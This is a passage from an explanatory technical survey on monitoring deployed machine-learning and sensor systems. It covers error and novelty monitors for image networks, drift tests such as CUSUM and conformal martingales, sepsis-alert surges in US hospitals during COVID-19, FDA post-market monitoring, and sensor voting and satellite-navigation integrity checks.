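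In most of the tests with new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on familiar images. These tests should be the easiest case, since the network is certain to be wrong about new kinds of object. With altered or crafted images, the detector missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Better novelty scores can't solve this problem, because the simulated detector already identified novel images perfectly.

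The ranking of real monitors also depended on whether they were judged on catching errors or on finding OOD images. Of the six that Guérin and colleagues compared, the box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding OOD images. Leaving out training examples that the network got wrong raised the box monitor's average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while about 68% of its flags were still correct.

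*Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (Wong, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar split in fetal ultrasound. The study trained 160 networks, some to recognise which part of the fetus an image showed and others to recognise features such as which scanner had produced it. The scanner networks were best at detecting images from other sites but worse than the anatomy networks at choosing which images to leave to a clinician, perhaps because an image from an unfamiliar scanner can still be easy to classify. Wong and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by OOD detection if it is used to show when a model needs retraining, and by errors avoided if it is used to refer difficult cases.

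Flagging an unfamiliar input is still useful when the model gets it right, because the right answer may be a coincidence. If a model was wrong on 2% of inputs in testing, its users can allow for that error rate within the validated conditions, but they have no such figure for inputs unlike any in the tests.

### Measuring benefit and cost separately

Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures, each an average over the inputs that a system is likely to meet:

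- Safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)
- Residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)
- Availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

S is a score for how safe the events following an input are, and M is a score for how much of its job the system gets done. Dario and colleagues simplified these measures for the runway experiment by treating each image separately and every error as equally dangerous. For n images, the measures become

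safety gain = wrong results flagged / n

residual hazard = wrong results not flagged / n

availability cost = correct results flagged / n.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, e. Dividing the safety gain by e gives the share of errors caught. Dividing the availability cost by 1 − e gives the false-flag rate, the share of correct results that the monitor flags.

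Any monitor should at least beat random flagging. Flagging a random fraction q of images gives a safety gain of qe and an availability cost of q(1 − e), where e is the model's error rate. Flagging half of all images this way catches half of all errors, but the accepted images still contain errors at the same rate as before.

### The runway experiment

The runway detector was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object-detection network. Dario and colleagues trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. The network had to draw a box around the runway and nothing else. They counted the box as correct only if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70% of the area covered by the two together, where 50% is more usual. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. (They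 also report that it found 78.1% of the runways, which would imply errors on at least 21.9% of images, so the two figures do not quite agree.)

Three monitors ran in sequence. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles. The input monitor rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, amount of edges or entropy. The activation monitor was a box monitor on the network's last layer, with ranges taken from correct detections in training.

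The last column of the table follows from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activation | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and activation | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
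| Input and activation | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught nearly half of the errors, leaving undetected errors on 10.5% of images. They also threw away correct results on 31.1% of images, about three for every error caught.

Together, the three monitors caught slightly fewer errors than three unrelated monitors with the same individual catch rates, which would catch errors on about 10.2% of images. Dario and colleagues nonetheless call the monitors complementary because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. The monitors rejected 41% of all images, yet the error rate among the rest fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. On their own, the ODD and input monitors performed so close to random flagging that the difference could be chance. The activation monitor was clearly better, since 38% of the images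 it rejected had errors.

This is a harsh test of the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce limits, not predict errors. The input monitor rejected 19% of ordinary test images, which is more worrying. Dario and colleagues mention a 1% cut-off as an example. If they used it at both ends of all four ranges, the monitor should have flagged at most about 8% of images like those in training. The new runways probably looked different enough from the original 22 to trigger many more flags.

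### Noise, fog and frosted glass

For a second test, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images in 15 ways, using five corruptions at three levels of severity. The ODD monitor cannot detect such changes, so they tested only the input and activation monitors. Some of the results were:

| Corruption and level | Detector wrong | Errors missed by input monitor | Correct results rejected by input monitor | Errors missed by activation monitor | Correct results rejected by activation monitor |
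|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 1 | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, 3 | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |
| Brightness, 3 | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 40.1% | 9.8% |
| Fog, 2 | 26.1% | 6.2% | 58.7% | 20.4% | 8.6% |
| Frosted blur, 2 | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

All figures are shares of all the images in that row.

Gaussian noise is random speckle like that from a poor sensor. The input monitor rejected 99.8% of images at the lowest noise level and every image at the two higher levels. It caught all the errors, but at the lowest level the detector was still right about two-thirds of the time. The noise probably changed the amount of edges and the entropy so much that hardly any image stayed within the monitor's limits.

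Under moderate frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, the input monitor missed about 85% of the errors. Only 31% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 39% of all images, so rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught more. This kind of blur moves pixels short distances, which can spoil the outline of a runway while barely changing the overall brightness, colour and variety of pixels.

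The activation monitor had little downside on ordinary images but was weak on corrupted ones. Dario and colleagues suggest that the same disturbances affect both the detector and the monitor, because the monitor relies on the detector's internal values. It probably also struggles because it checks the values behind each box the detector draws, and if noise makes the detector miss the runway, there may be no box to check. This type of monitor could likewise miss failures in which an alerting system gives no alert.

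The ODD excludes fog, so the input monitor is right to reject a foggy image if the aim is to stay within tested conditions, but the rejection is unnecessary if the detector could interpret the image correctly anyway. Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for corrupted images because they expect such images to be rare, but they find the rate for ordinary images unacceptable. They conclude that monitors like these still make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use, although they chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach and better ones may exist.

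### Results from roads and clinics

Monitors trained on a model's actual mistakes can do much better than monitors based on novelty scores, at least on familiar data. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested both kinds on a network that finds people in photographs. Without a monitor, the network found 64.3% of the people. With thresholds set for a 5% false-flag rate, it found about 65% of the people in the images that three novelty-score monitors accepted. For a monitor trained on examples of the network's failures, the figure was 84.5%. The percentage rose because the monitor rejected difficult images; the network did not find more people.

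Most of this advantage disappeared when the images changed. Across six sets of unusual images, including cartoons, paintings and bad weather, the network found an average of 34.2% of the people in images that the trained monitor accepted, compared with 32.8% for a nearest-neighbour monitor. On sketches, the trained monitor did worse than the nearest-neighbour one. *TrustLoRA* (2025) likewise reports that changes in image appearance make a classifier's errors much harder to separate from its correct answers. Training on known failures therefore helps most in conditions for which developers already have data.

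*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) compares several learned monitors with random flagging on images from cars. Random flagging had a safety gain of 20.2%, slightly more than two of the learned monitors, at a similar availability cost. The researchers' own monitor rejected correct results on only 1.4% of images, but its safety gain was 1.8%. They attribute the low gain to having already excluded the worst driving conditions, which left fewer errors to catch. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the totals range from 40% to 47%, so small differences between monitors mean little.

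A catch rate for one kind of fault may not apply to a similar one. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 methods, mainly on medical images. In photographs of reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink marks than for black ones. They found that colour differences lay mostly along directions in which the network's features already varied a lot, and the Mahalanobis score gives those directions less weight. Most of the other methods were also worse at detecting marks that did not resemble what the network was trained to recognise.

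### From single images to accidents

A monitor's accuracy on individual images can overstate how well it works in use. In a driving simulation by Guerin and colleagues, a pedestrian stepped out in front of a car, and any flag from the monitor triggered an emergency stop. On individual images, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors and unnecessarily rejected only 6.5% of images. But over 53 complete runs, it prevented half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%.

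The difference arose because one false flag ended the run. Each run lasted up to 220 images, so even a 1% false-flag rate would interrupt 89% of full-length runs if flags were independent. False flags can also be dangerous. In the same paper's example of a drone making an emergency landing, rejecting a safe site could leave only worse ones. *RESCUE* (2026), which tested monitors on simulated robots, therefore argues for evaluating a monitor together with the response to its flags. The choice of monitor and response also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

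### Ten breaches in a million inputs

False flags become a bigger problem when real breaches of the validated conditions are rare. Suppose a pipeline processes a million inputs a day, of which ten are truly outside its validated conditions. The monitor flags 90% of these ten and 1% of the valid inputs:

- False flags: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- True flags: 10 × 0.9 = 9

Only about one flag in 1,100 is right, and a false one appears roughly every nine seconds. Nobody could investigate them all.

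Raising the threshold reduces false flags but increases missed breaches. The table is based on the assumption that the novelty scores of valid inputs and breaches follow separate bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the rates above.

| False-flag rate | False flags a day | Breaches caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.0 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 2.6 |

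This hypothetical monitor has an AUROC of 99.5%, far better than most of the real ones described here, but it misses about three-quarters of the breaches when limited to ten false flags a day. The lowest false-flag rate is also hard to set reliably, because developers would expect only one false flag in every 100,000 valid inputs they tested.

The trade-off is usually worse for real monitors. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a monitor to detect when a car's lidar system, which scans the surroundings with a laser, had missed a road user ahead. To catch half of the scans with a miss, the monitor had to flag 24% of the good scans. Catching 90% meant flagging 64% of the good scans, and catching 95% meant flagging 76%.

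Another option is to report a breach only after the monitor flags several inputs in a row. If false flags at the 1% rate were independent, about 100 inputs a day would complete a run of two and only one would complete a run of three. The effect on detection depends on how long a breach lasts. If the ten breaches are consecutive and the monitor has an independent 90% chance of flagging each one, a rule requiring three flags in a row will detect the episode 99.5% of the time, after a short delay. If the breaches are isolated, even a rule requiring two in a row will catch only about one every five or six days, because the monitor would also have to falsely flag a valid input next to the breach.

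False flags are probably not independent, because an odd but harmless scene can trigger them for as long as it stays in view. If half of all false flags were followed by another, about 2,500 inputs a day would complete a run of three, compared with one a day if the flags were independent. Yatbaz and colleagues tried a more flexible approach, training their monitor on four successive scans, half a second apart, instead of a single scan. At a 95% catch rate, this reduced the share of good scans flagged only from 82% to 76%.

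## Detecting change across many inputs

A rule that waits for several flags in a row ignores every score below the threshold, so it can miss a small but lasting change. Suppose a monitor's novelty scores follow a bell curve, and its threshold flags 1% of normal inputs. A sensor then drifts, raising every score by half a standard deviation. The monitor now flags 3.4% of inputs, and none of those inputs stands out on its own. But the average of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation a tenth as large as that of a single score, so the drift moves this average by five of its standard deviations, which almost never happens by chance.

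### Comparing recent inputs with a reference set

A two-sample test measures how plausible it is that two sets of numbers came from the same source. For an alerting pipeline, one set can be the validation cases and the other a window of recent inputs. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of a set that lies at or below x. With 1,000 reference scores and 200 recent ones, chance produces a gap above 0.105 about 5% of the time. A rise of half a standard deviation creates a gap of about 0.20, which the test would usually detect. A rise of a tenth creates a gap of only 0.04, so the test would need far more data.

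Developers can run the test on the inputs or on the model's output. Testing heart rate, blood oxygen and other inputs separately shows which one changed, but every extra test adds false alarms, and separate tests can miss a change in how the inputs vary together. The output needs only one test, which picks up changes that affect the alerts but misses changes in anything the model ignores.

The 5% applies to a single test. If a hospital runs one every day and the results are independent, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days and is almost certain to have one within a year. Dividing the 5% by the number of planned tests solves this, but the hospital then has to decide in advance how long to monitor. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes another approach, recording the largest KS gap that each stream reaches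 over the monitoring period. The paper replaces this approach with a betting method, partly to avoid tuning a separate threshold for each classifier.

### Cumulative-sum charts

The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing. After each input, the monitor calculates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm if S_t exceeds a threshold h. Here z_t is the latest score, in standard deviations above its normal mean, and k is an allowance, usually half the size of the change that developers want to detect. While the scores are normal, subtracting k keeps pulling the sum back towards zero. After a lasting rise, the sum climbs.

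With k = 0.5, h = 5 and independent scores that follow a bell curve, the chart raises a false alarm about once in 930 inputs. It takes about 10 inputs to detect a rise of one standard deviation (the detection delay). Doubling h to 10 increases the average time between false alarms to about 141,000 inputs, while the delay only doubles to about 20.

The average run length is the average time to a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, point out that a chart with a finite average run length will certainly raise a false alarm eventually. Even when the average is long, the chance of an early false alarm can be substantial. Another weakness of classical CUSUM theory is that it generally assumes developers know the score distribution both before and after the change.

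### Betting against "no change"

A conformal test martingale limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and it does not require the scores to follow a bell curve. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook treatment, gives essentially these steps:

1. Give the new input a strangeness score, such as one of the novelty scores described earlier.
2. Rank it against the n earlier scores to get a p-value, p = (number of higher scores + u) / (n + 1), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. This formula is for scores without ties. A very strange input gets a p-value near 0.
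3. Bet on the p-value with a function f(p), chosen before the input arrives.
4. Multiply the winnings, so that M_t = M_{t−1} × f(p_t), starting from a stake of M₀ = 1.
5. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches a threshold c.

The method tests whether the inputs are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If they are, a new input is equally likely to take any rank, and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bet is then fair if the area under f(p) between 0 and 1 equals 1.

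The bet f(p) = 0.5/√p meets this condition, because the area under it from 0 to p is √p. It belongs to the power family of bets. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that these bets make the stake grow when there are unusually many small p-values. At p = 0.01, the bet multiplies the stake by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Three such inputs in a row multiply it by 5³ = 125, which takes a stake of 1 past a threshold of 100. At p = 0.25 the stake stays the same, and at p = 1 it halves.

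Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole lifetime:

P(M_t ≥ c at any time) ≤ 1/c.

In a fair game, the average stake over many runs stays at 1. Suppose each run stops betting once its stake reaches 100. If more than 1% of runs reached 100, their money alone would push the average above 1, which is impossible. So the lifetime chance of a false alarm with c = 100 is at most 1%, however often anyone checks the result.

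### Late changes and contaminated records

Three strange inputs are enough to reach 100 only if the stake is still near 1. During a long normal period, the typical stake shrinks by about 18% per input, although a few lucky runs keep the average at 1. After 100 normal inputs, the typical stake is about four billionths, and reaching 100 takes 15 inputs in a row at p = 0.01. After 1,000 normal inputs, it takes 123 such inputs.

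Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that a standard martingale's detection delay can grow in proportion to the time before the change, although the best achievable delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. Their method divides the initial money among many bets, one starting at each input, so a bet that starts just after the change has lost no money on earlier inputs. In their simulation, which used a steeper bet from the power family, the method detected the latest-occurring change they tried about 350 times faster than the standard method.

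The record that later inputs are ranked against can also become contaminated. After a change, inputs of the new kind join the record, so strange inputs gradually start to look normal. Developers can avoid this by freezing the record, but then any chance peculiarity of the frozen set affects every later comparison. If its scores happen to be slightly low, new scores will keep looking high, and the stake can grow even though nothing has changed. The safety-classifier study used a frozen set and acknowledged that it had not proved the lifetime guarantee for it.

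*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) restores a guarantee by deducting a penalty from each bet to cover the uncertainty in the frozen set. With 1,000 reference inputs and a 1% allowance for an unrepresentative set, the simplest version of the penalty is about 0.05. The stake then grows steadily only if the average rank moves more than about five percentage points from the middle, so the method will miss smaller changes. The method also starts new bets over time, and when a change came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal inputs, it detected the change two to five times faster than earlier martingales. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) needs no penalty because it calculates exactly how the next rank should be distributed, given the previous ones.

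Freezing the record has another advantage for an alerting pipeline. With a growing record, the pipeline can detect only changes in the inputs since monitoring began, not differences from the validation cases. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) simulated a harmful shift that was present from the first input, and the martingales did not grow. A hospital that installs a model validated elsewhere could have this problem. When the shift came soon after the start instead, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it, even though it cut accuracy by more than 10%.

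### When the change is harmless

A hospital admits more patients with influenza in winter than in summer. The order of the inputs therefore carries information, and a martingale with enough data will raise an alarm even if the model works equally well all year. The alarm is correct, because the inputs did change, but nobody needs to act on it. Readings taken from the same patient a minute apart also tend to be similar, which violates the assumption behind the 1/c limit. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns of this kind of dependence when a monitor's scores come from a forecasting model's errors.

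If the hospital has several years of records, comparing each month with the same month in earlier years would remove much of the seasonal effect. But seasonal changes can be harmful. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) note that a model can rely too much or too little on seasonal trends in diseases such as influenza, and they recommend checking accuracy by season.

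*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a martingale that adapts to mild changes in the inputs. In one example, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, the inputs change, but the training data include many such patients and their risk is easier to predict. An influx of patients older than any in the training data would be dangerous, as would a new microbe that caused especially severe illness in children.

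WATCH runs two martingales. One looks only at the inputs. The other ranks the model's errors, measured for example as |y − prediction|, where y is the true outcome. When the first detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish recent inputs from older ones and uses it to estimate

w(x) = (how common x is now) / (how common x was before).

It then gives each older case a weight of w(x) in the ranking. If young adults have become twice as common, the errors for earlier young adults count twice. If the second martingale still raises an alarm and the first has also detected a change, the inputs have probably moved too far for the weights to compensate. If only the second raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed (concept shift).

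In a test on a survey of medical spending, the researchers changed the mix of people after the first 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. A standard martingale raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. In another test, the researchers brightened photographs, and WATCH raised an alarm for the most severe change but not for the mildest.

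They also created concept shifts in three datasets. With a 1% limit on lifetime false alarms, WATCH detected the shifts after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for a method that tracked the error rate directly. A standard martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so the weights reduced unnecessary alarms but did not speed up detection. The researchers later corrected their main theorem, which had omitted an assumption about how each new case may depend on earlier ones. The correction does not affect these experiments.

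### Sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals in 2020

WATCH requires the true outcome of each case, which a hospital may not know for days. Until then, staff can see only the inputs and the alerts. American hospitals using the Epic Sepsis Model were in this situation when COVID-19 reached them in the spring of 2020. The medical-records company Epic Systems built the model from patient data.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the model's scores for 3 November 2019 to 25 April 2020 from four health systems, based in Michigan, New York, Massachusetts and Missouri. They counted an alert when a patient's score reached 6, with at most one alert per patient per day, and aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

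| Days since the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 to −15 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 to 6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 to 13 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 to 20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 to 27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 to 34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 to 41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose to 21%, partly because hospitals had cancelled elective operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. But if the only change had been the absence of patients who would not have set off an alert, the share would have risen to only 14%, and the number of alerts would not have grown by about 400 a day.

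These figures also show that the choice of statistic affects how soon a monitor can detect a change. In days 7 to 13, the number of alerts was slightly lower than in the week before, but the share of patients with an alert had already risen. If CUSUM charts use the eight weeks before the first case as their baseline, with k = 0.5 and h = 5, the chart of the share passes the threshold in days 14 to 20 and the chart of the alert count passes it a week later.

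The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation. Nurses had raised the problem, reporting alerts at levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A chart of the share might have given a warning about a week before the pause. That estimate uses pooled figures from all 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's figures would have been noisier.

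Accounts differ on what went wrong. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in July 2021 that the alerts were spurious and that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be a concept shift. In November, Wong and colleagues wrote only that such a shift could have caused the increase. They had not measured the model's accuracy, and they noted that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are overstretched. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan co-wrote both papers, so the difference probably reflects the limits of the evidence rather than a dispute between rival groups.

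Alert counts showed that nurses had more work and that something had changed, but not whether the extra alerts were false or whether the model was missing more cases of sepsis. A steady count can also look reassuring even if the model was unreliable from the start. *From Algorithm to Bedside* summarises a validation that compared the same model's scores with patients' diagnoses at a large academic hospital. The model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and its AUROC was only 63%.

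### Working with late diagnoses

Even when diagnoses arrive, hospitals need many of them to measure a change in accuracy. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examined 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. At the chosen threshold, 14.5% of alerts were correct. If that figure fell to 10%, a hospital would need diagnoses for about 550 alerts before the drop reached three standard errors. It would also have to check patients without alerts, because the model missed 38% of the sepsis cases. Treatment can also distort the outcomes, because if a nurse responds to a correct alert and prevents a predicted collapse, the hospital may record the alert as false.

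Confirming a small sample of cases quickly and estimating the rest can reduce the wait. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses predicted labels for most cases and corrects their bias with a few true labels. Suppose the predicted labels give an error rate of 5% across 10,000 cases. In a random sample of 200 that doctors have checked, the predicted labels give 6%, but the true error rate is 9%. The method adds the three-point difference to the 5%, for an estimate of 8%.

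Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones without using any diagnoses. Their monitor generates many versions of the model's last layer that are plausible given the training data. It finds the version that disagrees most often with the original model on a batch of new patients, and raises an alarm if that disagreement is unusually high for a batch of familiar patients. The researchers tested the monitor on several datasets, including hospital records used to predict death within 14 days, and reported few false alarms when a change was harmless. Their proof that the method works depends on assumptions about the kind of change. Like any check that uses only the inputs, the monitor will miss a concept shift that leaves patients' readings unchanged.

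### How hospitals monitor their models

These methods are more advanced than usual hospital practice. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes current monitoring as manual and reliant on coarse averages, and argues for formal hypothesis tests instead. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of the field, most studies focus on detecting a shift without assessing whether it makes the model worse.

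Hospitals can anticipate some changes without statistics. Finlayson and colleagues cite a more sensitive blood test, a new coding system for diagnoses and a routine software update that redefines a variable. They recommend that a committee learn of such changes and check the affected models, and that front-line staff have an easy way to report problems.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has so far made its main request to manufacturers. In draft guidance from January 2025, it told them that they "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Such guidance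 is not legally binding.

The FDA is still gathering views on how monitoring should work. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists six areas on which the agency has requested comments, including what should trigger a response and what that response should be. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI.

Manufacturers can also change a model after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer with an approved change plan can make the planned changes without a new submission. A hospital that monitors such a model would need to recalculate its reference scores after each update, or the chart could show the update as a shift.

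A national picture of how these devices perform may take several years. In November 2026 the president of ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, said it had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. He was still looking for hospitals to take part (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI*, 2026). ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on 3 December. Yesil writes in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026) that recruitment will run until March 2027 and that the project will analyse more than 12 months of data, so full results are unlikely before 2028.

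Healthcare providers can report AI errors to ECRI, which extended its reporting network for medical device problems to AI in August (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). These reports depend on someone noticing a problem, as Michigan's nurses did in 2020.

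## Cross-checking sensors against one another

Novelty scores and drift charts compare new inputs with older ones, so they depend on a record of what is normal. Engineers can also compare sensors that measure the same thing at the same time. If two thermometers in one room differ by 15 degrees, at least one is wrong, whether the cause is a flat battery, direct sunlight or something unforeseen. The comparison works even in conditions never recorded before, unless they cause the same error in both thermometers.

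### How large a gap is too large

Two working sensors never agree exactly, so engineers need a rule for deciding when they disagree too much. Software that tracks moving objects commonly uses an innovation test. The innovation, d, is the gap between a new measurement, z, and the value that the other sensors predict for it, ẑ:

d = z − ẑ.

The test scales this gap by its expected covariance, S, which combines the usual errors of the measurement with those of the prediction:

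q = dᵀ S⁻¹ d.

This is the formula for the Mahalanobis score, except that it measures the distance from another sensor's prediction instead of the average of the training data. If the errors are normally distributed and S is correct, q has a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are numbers in z.

Suppose a radar predicts an aircraft's position, and the aircraft's satellite receiver reports a position 3 units further east and 1 unit further north. Each unit is one standard deviation of the expected gap, and the errors in the two directions are independent, so S is the identity matrix. Then q = 3² + 1² = 10. With two degrees of freedom, the chance that a score exceeds q is e^(−q/2), which puts the 99% limit at 9.21. Working sensors would produce a score of 10 or more in only about 0.7% of checks, so the test flags the disagreement, but it doesn't show which sensor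 is wrong.

The result depends on S. If the prediction is uncertain enough that the gap has a variance of 4 in each direction instead of 1, the same gap scores only 2.5 and passes. Engineers usually estimate S from the sensors' errors in testing, so its value comes from the validated conditions. If heavy rain doubles the radar's errors, the test will raise more flags even though nothing has broken. Those flags are arguably correct, since nobody measured the tracker's accuracy in such rain.

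A slow drift can get past the test if the prediction relies on earlier readings from the same sensor. A text on satellite navigation hosted by SatSleuth gives this warning about the Kalman filter, the standard method for updating a prediction with each new measurement. Suppose a filter moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading, and the sensor drifts by 0.1 standard deviations per reading. The gap between reading and prediction settles at 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 standard deviations, which is too small to flag. After 100 readings the sensor is off by 10 standard deviations, and the estimate has followed it almost all the way. Predicting the reading only from other sensors would catch the drift, as would a cumulative-sum chart of the gaps with an allowance below 0.5 standard deviations.

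### Voting

With three sensors, the pipeline can often identify which one is wrong. If they read 100, 101 and 160, the average is about 120, which matches none of them, but the median is 101. Taking the median is a simple form of voting in which a single bad reading can't move the result outside the range of the two good ones.

For yes-or-no alarms, engineers choose how many sensors have to agree. In the table, each sensor raises a false alarm in one check in 1,000 and misses one real event in 100, and all errors are independent.

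| Rule for raising an alert | False alarms | Missed events |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two sensors | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both of two sensors | 1 in a million | 2 in 100 |
| Any two of three sensors | 3 in a million | 3 in 10,000 |

Adding a second sensor reduces either missed alarms or false alarms, but roughly doubles the other. A third sensor can reduce both, which is why two-out-of-three voting is common in safety equipment. But voting works only when the majority is right. If ice blocks two of an aircraft's three airspeed tubes in the same way, the vote will discard the only correct reading.

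### Five satellites to detect a fault, six to exclude it

Satellite navigation uses a more general version of the same idea. A receiver times the signal from each satellite to measure its distance, then uses these distances to calculate four unknowns: its position in three dimensions and the error of its own clock. This requires at least four satellites. With only four, the receiver can always find a solution that fits the measurements exactly, so a wrong distance produces a wrong position with no mismatch to reveal the error.

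A fifth satellite provides a check, because five distances will normally fit one position only if they are all about right. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) tests this fit inside the receiver. According to the *ARAIM milestone 2 report*, the method has been known in aviation since the late 1980s. Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, describe the two most common versions. One finds the best-fitting position, adds up the squared leftover errors and compares the total with a chi-square limit. The other, called solution separation, recalculates the position without each satellite in turn and checks how far it moves.

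Suppose three thermometers measure the same temperature and read 20, 20 and 24 degrees, each with a standard error of 1. The best estimate is their average, 21.33. The readings differ from it by −1.33, −1.33 and 2.67, and the squares of these differences add up to 10.67. With three readings and one unknown, there are 3 − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, so the 99% limit is 9.21. The sum exceeds this limit, so the test detects a fault.

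To find the faulty thermometer, the software leaves out each reading in turn and tests the remaining pair. The two readings left after removing the 24 agree. Removing one of the 20s leaves 20 and 24, which score 8, above the limit of 6.63 for one degree of freedom. The software can therefore exclude the 24. With only two thermometers, reading 20 and 24, it would still detect the fault but couldn't tell which thermometer was faulty, because leaving out either reading would leave nothing to compare the other with.

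A system with m unknowns generally needs m + 1 measurements to detect a single fault and m + 2 to exclude the faulty one. For a single temperature, two thermometers can detect a fault and three can exclude the faulty reading. Satellite navigation has four unknowns, so it needs five satellites for detection and six for exclusion.

FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of the US aviation regulator's guidance for pilots, gives the same numbers. According to the chapter, pilots need the check on board because Global Positioning System (GPS) ground controllers can take up to two hours to detect and correct a bad satellite. A barometric altimeter, which measures height from air pressure, can replace one of the satellites in the check. The pilot has to enter the current pressure setting, and the FAA warns against using GPS altitude instead because its large vertical errors would invalidate the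 check. Even with smaller errors, comparing GPS with its own altitude would add no independent information.

A receiver with too few satellites can't run the test, which is different from passing it. The FAA describes separate messages for the two situations.

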